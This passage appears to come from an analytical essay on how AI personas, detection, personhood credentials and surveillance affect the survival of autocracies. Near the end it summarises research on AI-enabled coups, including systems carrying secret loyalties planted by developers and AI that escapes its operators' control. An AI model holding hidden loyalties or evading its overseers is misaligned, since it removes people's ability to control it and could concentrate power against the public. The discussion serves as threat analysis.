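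Detection may become even harder as ordinary people use AI to write. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary posts too. Its ordinary channels were about 40 times more similar to each other than real ones are, and every detector failed. People do not yet write like that, but campaigns will stand out less as more people let a model polish their posts.

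Bots may be easier to detect from the connections between accounts than from text. *CSC* (2026) describes a test that replaced selected bots' posts with posts by humans. A text-based detector that had caught every bot then caught only 60 percent, while one based on the accounts' connections held steady. But the test left those connections unchanged, so it could hardly have hurt the second detector. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) argues that a language model cannot easily rewrite a network. A government that controls the platform, though, could order it to give personas old accounts and real-looking followers.

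Such a government could also decide who runs the detector and who sees the results. Kunst and colleagues note that platforms in non-democratic countries must share data with the government but not with researchers. Even in the European Union, where the law gives researchers a right to some data, platforms have delayed or refused requests.

The detector would also help a regime find protesters. People who answer a call to protest on Saturday at six post the same image and hashtag on the same evening, and these are the traces that Pacheco and colleagues used to link accounts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to tell from a coordinated campaign. A regime could remove the organisers' accounts as "inauthentic" and leave its own accounts up.

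On a platform the incumbent does not control, a rough estimate of how many voices are fake might be enough for people to correct for them. Outside researchers could publish such an estimate without identifying any individual persona. People would also know that others had heard the estimate, so Marta could expect them to make the same correction.

### What AI companies can see and stop

A company that sells access to a language model sees what an operator asks the model for, which platforms don't see. OpenAI, for example, found that the operators of the data-centre campaign had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms, and then banned them. A ban slows an operator down, and publishing the findings alerts platforms and readers to the operation.

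But an operator can change models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't see what people ask it, refuse a particular user's requests or take the files back. The Chinese police teams reportedly used open-weight models, so a ban on one ChatGPT account would barely affect them.

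Companies could also watermark their models' text with a statistical pattern in word choice that software can recognise. Kunst and colleagues point out that small edits can destroy the pattern and that people who run open-weight models can avoid it. AI companies can therefore make careless operations harder to run and expose some of them, but they probably can't stop a government that runs models on its own computers.

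### One person, one credential

Instead of trying to recognise machines, a forum could ask people to prove that they are human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who. It relies on two things that AI systems can't do, which are to appear in the physical world and to break modern cryptography. One way to build it works like this:

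1. Marta goes to an issuer, such as a tax office or a university, and shows that she is a person, for instance with her passport. The issuer checks that it has not already given her a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone calculates a pseudonym, H(secret number, name of the forum). H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
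4. The phone sends the forum the pseudonym and a "zero-knowledge proof", which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that an accepted issuer signed the number behind the pseudonym.

If Marta tries to open a second account on the same forum, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum turns her away. On another forum the pseudonym is different, so the two forums can't tell that she is the same person, even if they compare records with the issuer. To limit theft and sale, the credential expires or she has to confirm periodically that it is still hers.

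In the dilution model, a government needed about 0.59 personas per citizen to stall a protest, or about 295,000 in Marta's city. If she counted only accounts with credentials, the government would need that many credentials. It could buy them from people, but each person has only one per issuer to sell. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend having several issuers, so that none has too much power, but not so many that one person can collect dozens of credentials.

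The scheme doesn't show that the student lives in the city or that he means what he writes. A separate credential could confirm where he lives, but nothing can confirm that he will stay at home on Saturday.

The scheme depends on the issuer being honest, and an incumbent that issues the credentials can give them to people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues list fraudulent credentials among the risks and suggest outside audits. An audit that only compared the number of credentials with the population would catch little. If 300,000 of the city's 500,000 people enrol, the government can create 200,000 false credentials without exceeding the population. That is 0.67 personas for every real holder, enough to stall the protest. The privacy that protects Marta would also protect the personas, because nobody could trace a credential to the person who is supposed to hold it.

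An issuer outside the country would have no reason to help the incumbent, but the incumbent could block it. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government might withhold credentials from dissidents, and that readers may come to dismiss anyone without one. If both happened, dissidents would be worse off than if credentials had never existed.

### When the police issue the identity

China has built an identity system that resembles a personhood credential but protects people from companies, not from the state. The Ministry of Public Security's rules for it, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on 15 July 2025. According to Nationality for All's *China*, people enrol in a government app by scanning an identity document and their face and entering a phone number. Each person gets a string of letters and digits that doesn't contain their name but corresponds to their legal identity.

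Chinese law already required many online services to check who their users are. Under the new system, a platform that needs only to check a user's identity learns whether the check succeeded, and normally may not ask for the person's details. This improves privacy, since fewer companies hold identity data that criminals could steal. But the state service still knows which person each string belongs to. It needs consent to use or share the data for other purposes, unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. In Adler and colleagues' scheme, the issuer would be unable to trace a user.

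Enrolment is voluntary, and platforms must give the same service to people who verify themselves in other ways. According to official figures in *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), 40 million people, about 3 percent of the population, had enrolled after a year, and more than 530 apps and sites had joined, including WeChat and Weibo. Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 (2025) warned that the draft rules would restrict expression and hinder the work of rights defenders.

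In November 2026 the government added rules for a "distributed digital identity" that people could use across industries and platforms. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026), users manage their own identity information, and registration is again voluntary. The police ministry verifies individuals, while a separate office verifies state bodies. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) predicts that the rules will erode what remains of online anonymity.

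Neither set of rules mentions accounts that officials run under invented names, so these accounts have no written exemption. They may not need one, because the ministry that decides who counts as a real person also runs the police. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement said the operations ran partly through fake accounts, on networks that included Weibo and WeChat. OpenAI could not confirm all of the user's claims. If this claim is true, identity checks on Chinese platforms have not kept out the state's own fake accounts.

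A system like this could leave Marta worse off. She would have more reason to believe a persona that had passed an official check, and to fear that the police could find her if she replied to the post about Saturday. The fear may matter more, because in the threshold model a small rise in everyone's threshold stalled the protest as effectively as heavy dilution did.

### Real people with supplied words

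Even an honest issuer can't stop cyborg propaganda, because the people who post the AI-written text are who they say they are and would pass the check. Kunst and colleagues cite LogiVote, a commercial tool that writes a different comment for each supporter to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Such campaigns still need to recruit real people, so some encourage their users to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours who might join.

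Credentials have some value even here, because the regime would still need people. China's 20 million volunteers are about 1.4 percent of its population, which would be 7,000 people in a city the size of Marta's. Each would have to run 42 accounts to fill 295,000. With one account each, they would add about 1.4 voices per 100 citizens, far below the 59 needed. They could compensate by posting more often, unless the forum also limited how many posts a credential holder could make in a day. Credentials could prevent a few people from looking like a crowd, but Marta couldn't use them to tell whether her cousin believes what he posted.

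Kunst and colleagues propose that companies that write and distribute such posts should have to register as political campaign organisations and disclose who pays them. This may work in a democracy, but it won't work where the government is the client.

They also think dissidents could use the same tools. A coordinating app could release thousands of critical posts at the same moment, so that nobody has to speak first and the state can't punish everyone. This would give dissidents online the safety in numbers that Jehiel and Leduc describe. It would work only if participants trusted whoever ran the app, because the app would hold a list of everyone willing to criticise the government.

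### What people can see for themselves

It is hard to fake a person in a square when others are there to see, or a closed shop when people walk past it. A regime can also fill a square by ordering civil servants to attend a rally, but it needs one real person for every apparent supporter. Marta can trust a colleague she knows personally because she knows where he lives and whether he kept his last promise, and because he would lose her friendship if he lied.

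These signs travel slowly compared with a popular post, which could reach thousands of people in an hour. Suppose Marta hears on Wednesday from someone she trusts that people are going on Saturday, and she tells 20 people she trusts. The next day each of them tells 20 others, and the day after that each of those tells 20 more. By the end of Friday, the news has reached at most 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 people. Even if they all go, that is fewer than the 10,000 she needs in the example based on Jehiel and Leduc's model. If only half of the listeners pass it on, it reaches 2,220. Friends also know many of the same people, which lowers the number further.

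The news also becomes less reliable as it passes from one person to the next. If each person is 90 percent likely to be honest and well informed, a message that has passed through three people is only about 73 percent likely to be right. A public act is reliable evidence only to people who see it in person. Someone in the next city has to rely on a video, which AI can fake.

Waiting to see the crowd takes even longer. Without personas, the protest with thresholds averaging 25 percent took six steps to grow past half the city. If people learn the size of the crowd only from a weekly march, those six steps take six weeks, about as long as the Leipzig marches took to grow from several thousand people to several hundred thousand. An incumbent that made people distrust everything online would therefore gain weeks in which to arrest people or make concessions, but it would not prevent such a protest.

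A movement could do the slow work of verifying people in advance. Adler and colleagues mention social connections as one possible basis for credentials, alongside government documents and biometric data such as eye scans. A union or a congregation could give a credential to everyone its members know in person. Those people could later announce online that they were going to a protest on Saturday, and readers who trusted the union could count them without learning their names. They would need a platform that the government doesn't run. An informer who joined the union would also get a credential, though only one. If the police seized the union's records, they could not work out who had written which post, but they might find a list of members, which could be enough to arrest them all.

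## What this would mean for how long regimes last

Even if personas kept Marta and everyone like her at home for good, her government could still fall, because most autocrats lose power to people inside their own regimes. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, by the political scientist Svolik, lists 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or handed over to an heir. Svolik could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

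| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders forced him out (a coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964 therefore counts as one.

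### How many years personas could add

If 5 percent of rulers fall each year, a ruler can expect to last 1/0.05 = 20 years. If uprisings cause 11 percent of those falls and personas prevent every uprising, the annual risk drops to 4.45 percent and the expected rule becomes

1/(0.05 × (1 − 0.11)) ≈ 22.5 years

The average autocrat would stay in power two and a half years longer if personas prevented every uprising, and just over one year longer if they prevented half.

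Some autocrats would gain much more than the average. Svolik calls autocrats "established" once they have gathered so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove them. Among them, Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign army and Muammar Gaddafi to an uprising, while Stalin died of a stroke. Because established autocrats have little to fear from their inner circles, uprisings make up more of their remaining risk of losing power. If uprisings make up half of that risk, preventing them would double an autocrat's expected time in power.

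Uprisings have also become a more common way for autocrats to fall. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* extended Svolik's data to 2012. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of the autocrats who lost office fell to military coups, compared with less than 10 percent in the last decade of the data. The share who fell amid revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012. Using a quarter in the calculation gives an expected rule of about 27 years. But those three years included the Arab Spring, and Nord, Altman and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026* describes a resurgence of military coups in the Sahel, the region just south of the Sahara.

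The number of coups depends on the definition. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites one dataset with 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024, and another with about 145 irregular exits of every kind between 1945 and 2015. Coups make up more than half of the exits in the smaller dataset too, so insiders are the main danger to leaders in either dataset.

A regime can survive the fall of its ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 percent of the revolts that toppled a leader, but only 10 percent of successful coups. Applying those rates to Svolik's counts gives about 14 democracies after uprisings and about 20 after coups. If all 30 leaders who stepped down under pressure made way for democracy, the total is about 64, and public pressure caused about 44 of them. This is only a rough guide, because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same leaders,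 but it suggests that a government able to prevent all protest would avoid about a fifth of leaders' falls and two-thirds of the transitions to democracy. Marta wants a different system of government, so the second figure matters more to her.

Dictatorships already last longer than they used to. Democracy Digest reports an estimate by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. They credit digital tools with some of the increase. The decline of military regimes, which change leaders mainly through coups, is probably another reason. They made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, and less than 10 percent by the time Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote.

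### More protest movements, fewer victories

Governments became better at surviving protest before they had language models. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers campaigns that sought to remove a national leader or win independence. The success rate of the nonviolent ones fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to less than 34 percent since 2010. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell over the same period from 2.7 percent of the population to 1.3 percent. In Marta's city, that is a fall from 13,500 people to 6,500, and in the example based on Jehiel and Leduc's model she needs 10,000 before she will go.

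Yet people launched 96 nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the previous decade, which was itself a record. In the threshold model, dilution would produce this pattern of more movements that stay smaller. However, the decline in size began in the 2000s, when no government had AI personas. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves, though she also notes that regimes have learned to infiltrate and divide them.

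Rulers may have faced about as many successful campaigns as before even though the success rate fell, so the lower rate does not prove that they are safer. The rate stayed above 40 percent until about 2010. Forty percent of 60 campaigns is 24, while a third of 96 campaigns is 32.

Harvard's Ash Center gives a bleaker figure on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, where it reports that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated. The difference from Chenoweth's number probably reflects a narrower set of movements and a longer period. There is also some reason to distrust the field's statistics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) re-examined the best-known study of such campaigns, by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, and found misreported results and conclusions that changed with modest changes to the method. It disputes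 the claim that peaceful movements do much better than violent ones, but not the recent decline.

### How a protest can set off a coup

Preventing uprisings would probably do more for an incumbent than the first calculation implies, because protests also help insiders plot. Like Marta, a general who wants to remove the president needs others to act with him, and asking them is dangerous.

*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models the two problems together. A large protest pools what many citizens know about the leadership into a signal that every member of the elite can see. Suppose a coup needs three of five garrison commanders, and one of them thinks each of the others is 30 percent likely to join. The chance that at least two of the four will join is 35 percent. If a huge crowd fills the capital and he raises his estimate for each of them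 to 60 percent, the chance becomes 82 percent. He can have good reason to do this even if he learned little new about the president, because he knows that the other commanders saw the same crowd and that they know he saw it. In the model, elites therefore react more strongly to protests than the information in them would justify.

Casper and Tyson also found that protests have a stronger effect on coups in countries with free media. This fits the model, since commanders can only coordinate on a crowd they all know about. Hiding the crowd would therefore help an incumbent, but personas are not well suited to hiding it from generals, who receive police reports and can see the crowd themselves. Personas would help mainly by keeping the crowd small.

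*Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, by Johnson and Thyne, adds that protests make foreign governments less likely to punish coup plotters, and that this effect should be strongest when the protests are peaceful or near the capital. In a recent example, youth protests over water and power cuts in Madagascar ended in a military coup against President Andry Rajoelina, according to *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026).

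Nobody knows what share of coups depended on protests. If it were a third, and personas prevented all of those coups, every uprising and every resignation under public pressure, the risk of losing power would fall by 43 percent. The expected length of rule would then rise from 20 years to 35.

### What rulers concede when they fear a crowd

Fear of protest can restrain a ruler even in years when nobody protests. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001). In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump. The elite can buy them off with concessions, but everyone knows the elite will take these back once the threat has passed. If the threat returns often, the poor can accept the offer, because they will soon be able to demand more. If it rarely returns, they will settle only for a lasting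 transfer of power, such as the vote.

For example, suppose revolt is worth 10 to each citizen and the ruler can concede at most 2 a year. He concedes only when people can revolt, and people value each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's. If people can revolt in half of all years, they can expect 2 now and an average of 1 in every later year, worth 11 in total, so they accept the offer. If personas reduce this to one year in five, the offer is worth 5.6, and people refuse it.

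With personas, this ruler would have to make concessions in fewer years, so he would give people less. But whenever a movement did overcome the personas, temporary concessions would no longer satisfy it, and he would have to share power or fight. Only a ruler who could prevent the threat entirely would avoid this. Marta could be much worse off even if the government lasted no longer than before.

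*How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites Xu Xu's finding that digital surveillance also lets rulers spend less on buying support, because they can target repression more precisely.

A ruler's restraint depends on how likely he thinks a revolt or coup is. Smith (2022) studies how governments become more or less accountable as leaders' beliefs about this risk change. A ruler who underestimates the risk will concede too little, and fake citizens could lead him to underestimate it.

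### When the ruler believes his own supporters

In December 1989, the Romanian government called a rally in Bucharest for Nicolae Ceaușescu to condemn riots in the city of Timișoara. About 100,000 people came and demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army stopped using force against them. As Svolik recounts, the authorities arrested Ceaușescu within three days and executed him after a summary trial. It's reasonable to infer that years of compulsory displays of support had misled both him and his opponents about how popular he was.

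A central government can subtract its own personas when it measures public opinion, but it can't subtract those it doesn't know about. Suppose people in a province write 1,000 genuine posts about the government, and 300 of them are favourable. The central government adds 500 favourable posts and keeps a record of them. The governor, whose promotion depends on a contented province, secretly adds 400 more. The central government then finds 1,200 favourable posts out of 1,900, removes its own 500, and concludes that half the province supports it, when the true figure is 30 percent.

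Officials can also distort the figures in the other direction. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local authorities may underreport trouble when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. A police department that wanted a larger budget could use AI personas to pose as a few hundred dissidents. Online complaints can expose local officials in China to the central government, so these officials would have the most to gain from drowning out complaints with personas posing as contented neighbours.

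The centre has remedies. It can run confidential surveys and, if it controls the platform, look for accounts that share devices or log in from government offices. It could also require offices to register their personas. Zhanggong's commentators reported their posts upwards to claim credit, so some officials would comply. But an official may register 100 personas for credit and hide another 400. The problem is therefore probably worse where several agencies compete for the ruler's favour, each with its own contractors, than where one office runs all the personas.

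Worse information could easily cancel out what the ruler gains. A ruler who wrongly thinks half the country supports him may double the price of bread or cut the army's pay. In the first calculation, preventing every uprising reduced the annual risk of falling from 5 percent to 4.45 percent. If mistakes like these raised the risk from all other causes by just 12 percent, the total would be back to about 5 percent.

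### Surveillance compared with persuasion

The evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest is stronger than the evidence that personas do. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest in China with government purchases of AI. After an episode of unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition systems, mostly in the following quarter. Since police buy more where they expect trouble, simply comparing places with many and few systems would be misleading, so the paper used weather conditions that make unrest more likely everywhere. The same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference.

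This comes close to the test that nobody has run for personas, because it observes unrest itself and part of the cause is due to chance. But it measures local unrest, which is weak evidence about whether the Communist Party will rule for longer. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main source of China's political stability. They did find that police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and that a larger share of the staff they hired did skilled desk jobs. Companies that won facial recognition contracts after unrest had produced about 49 percent more software products two years later and were three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments can buy what China's police have paid to develop.

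The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) argues that software lets a regime watch more people than the Stasi did, with far fewer staff. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps police identify people they already suspect, but doubt that it can find unknown opponents among millions of citizens. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a serious threat, and a system judges 99 percent of people correctly. In Marta's city of half a million, it would flag about 50 real threats and 5,000 innocent people. The police could pursue everyone it flags and anger thousands, or make the system less sensitive and miss some of the people they most want to find. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

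The arithmetic is right for a single check, but the police can run a second. If the second system were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, it would narrow the list to about 49 real threats and 50 innocent people. A language model that reads everything a suspect has written might serve as the second check, though its mistakes would not be fully independent, because both systems are likely to flag someone who has joked about the president. The regime can also respond mildly. Warning 5,000 people by phone would cost little and might frighten more of them than it angered.

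Two of their other objections are harder to answer with better software. People change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and officials feed it misleading data or use it for their own ends. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. The episode taught people across the country not to trust the codes.

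### When machines replace soldiers and officials

Crowds often win because soldiers, officials or business leaders stop cooperating with the regime. Chenoweth gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused orders to shoot. *Why do some Gen Z protests succeed and others fail?* (2025) reports that recent uprisings succeeded where governments were divided or vulnerable, and failed in Iran and Morocco, where the security forces stayed united.

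Machines that did these people's jobs would not have to be won over or persuaded to shoot. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that autocracies run with AI would have no such limit. In the regime-change game, toppling a regime whose soldiers might desert could take 10 percent of citizens. If neither the police nor the economy needed people, it could take more than 100 percent, so no protest of any size would succeed. Strikes like Solidarity's would also lose their force.

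The government would then have little reason to run personas, except to avoid embarrassment. Personas matter most to a regime that still depends on people a crowd could win over, and that includes every autocracy in the data on how rulers fall.

Control over such machines could also help someone seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have always required the cooperation of many people, and that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that developers build into systems other people will use, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models. Davidson's interview with Wiblin, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), describes three routes. Someone could turn an existing army's AI against the government, a private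 group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

This could lengthen or shorten a sitting autocrat's rule. If the machines obeyed only him, he would no longer have to fear coups, which caused 68 percent of the falls from power in Svolik's data. His expected rule would rise from 20 years to about 62. If he could also prevent uprisings and resignations under public pressure, it would rise to about 168 years, so old age would end his rule first. But if an engineer, a general or a foreign supplier had hidden a different loyalty in the system, he could lose power in an afternoon, even if no soldiers changed sides.

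### Whether an autocracy could become permanent

To last long after its rulers die, a regime needs an extremely low risk of falling each year. If the risk is 1 percent a year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the chance is 37 percent. AI personas could not reduce the risk that far by themselves, because they affect only some of the ways regimes fall.

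*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers more generally what could make totalitarian regimes last. Caplan argued that these regimes are vulnerable when a committed leader dies, because his successors may relax the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao. They are also vulnerable to freer neighbouring countries, because people can compare their lives with those of foreigners and sometimes escape. He therefore worried about technologies that could extend leaders' lives or screen out disloyal people, and most of all about a world government, which would have no neighbours. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

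In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all the work people do could solve the succession problem, because AI systems that never age could keep pursuing a ruler's goals. Copying errors need not change those goals over time, because the systems could store several copies and correct any that differed from the majority. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, a majority of three would be corrupted about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of seven about once in 2.9 million. Finnveden and colleagues think that institutions like this could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument assumes that people learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, and that one institution, or several cooperating ones, becomes too strong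 for anyone to overthrow. They argue that this outcome is possible but do not claim that it is likely.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, contends that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. An AI agent can cross borders, and the police can't frighten it into confessing or obeying. If AI also takes people's jobs, the regime will have more idle and angry citizens to manage while its systems become harder to control. This is a serious objection to Finnveden and colleagues' assumption of obedient AI. The objection would not reassure Marta much, though, since a system that escaped the government's control would not necessarily help her.

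Pan and Roberts, who studied the Zhanggong emails with King, were also sceptical when Truex interviewed them. Pan recalled that people once expected social media to liberate citizens, and she doubts that AI inherently favours either governments or citizens. AI makes text very easy to produce, but people have no more attention to give it than before. Roberts expects governments and citizens to keep adapting to each other, as they have over censorship. She described an argument by Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue, that censorship can weaken a regime's own AI. If people never write anything rebellious, a system has few examples of rebellion to learn from, and it may fail when a crisis suddenly produces a lot of it. This probably matters less for a general language model, which can learn about revolt from other countries' history, than for a system trained only on local posts.

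These doubts are most convincing for the next few years, while regimes still rely on human officials and have to guess what people think. They matter less if AI comes to do the work of governing and fighting, because a regime might then not care what people think. The evidence so far gives no reason to treat autocracy as irreversible. Nord and colleagues found that about 70 percent of autocracies that begin to democratise complete the change. However, only 18 countries were democratising in 2025, compared with 27 in 2005.

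### Elected incumbents

An elected incumbent can lose office without any collective action. If Marta lived in a democracy, she could vote against the government in secret. To prevent that, personas would have to change whom she voted for or keep her from voting, and the study of Russia's fake Americans in 2016 found no sign that light exposure to them changed whom people voted for. A government also learns from an honest election how much real support it has, so an elected leader is less likely than Ceaușescu to believe his own fake supporters for long.

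However, an elected leader may need to suppress protest only once. Suppose he faces an election every four years and has an even chance of losing each one. He can expect to serve two terms, or eight years. If personas reduced his chance of losing to 45 percent, he would gain less than a year. But if they suppressed protest during the few weeks in which he took control of the courts and the election commission, he could rule for as long as an autocrat does, which was 20 years in the earlier example.

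Many elected leaders have started down this path. Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005, though some were already autocracies. Governments in 32 of the 44 were censoring the media, and 30 were repressing civil society. In the United States, the index of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, while the quality of elections stayed about the same.

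Democracies do not reliably keep these tools out either. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and military use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as centralised personal data and weak human oversight, in democracies and autocracies alike, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government.

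An elected incumbent's personas could also urge people to wait for the next election, an argument that an autocrat's personas could not make. When the government dismisses a judge, the bus driver can say, without praising the dismissal or claiming that nobody will march, that he is angry too and that there will be an election in two years. Many sincere citizens will say the same, and it is sensible advice if the election is fair. But Marta would have to judge in advance whether it will be fair, because by the time she found out, protest might be much more dangerous.
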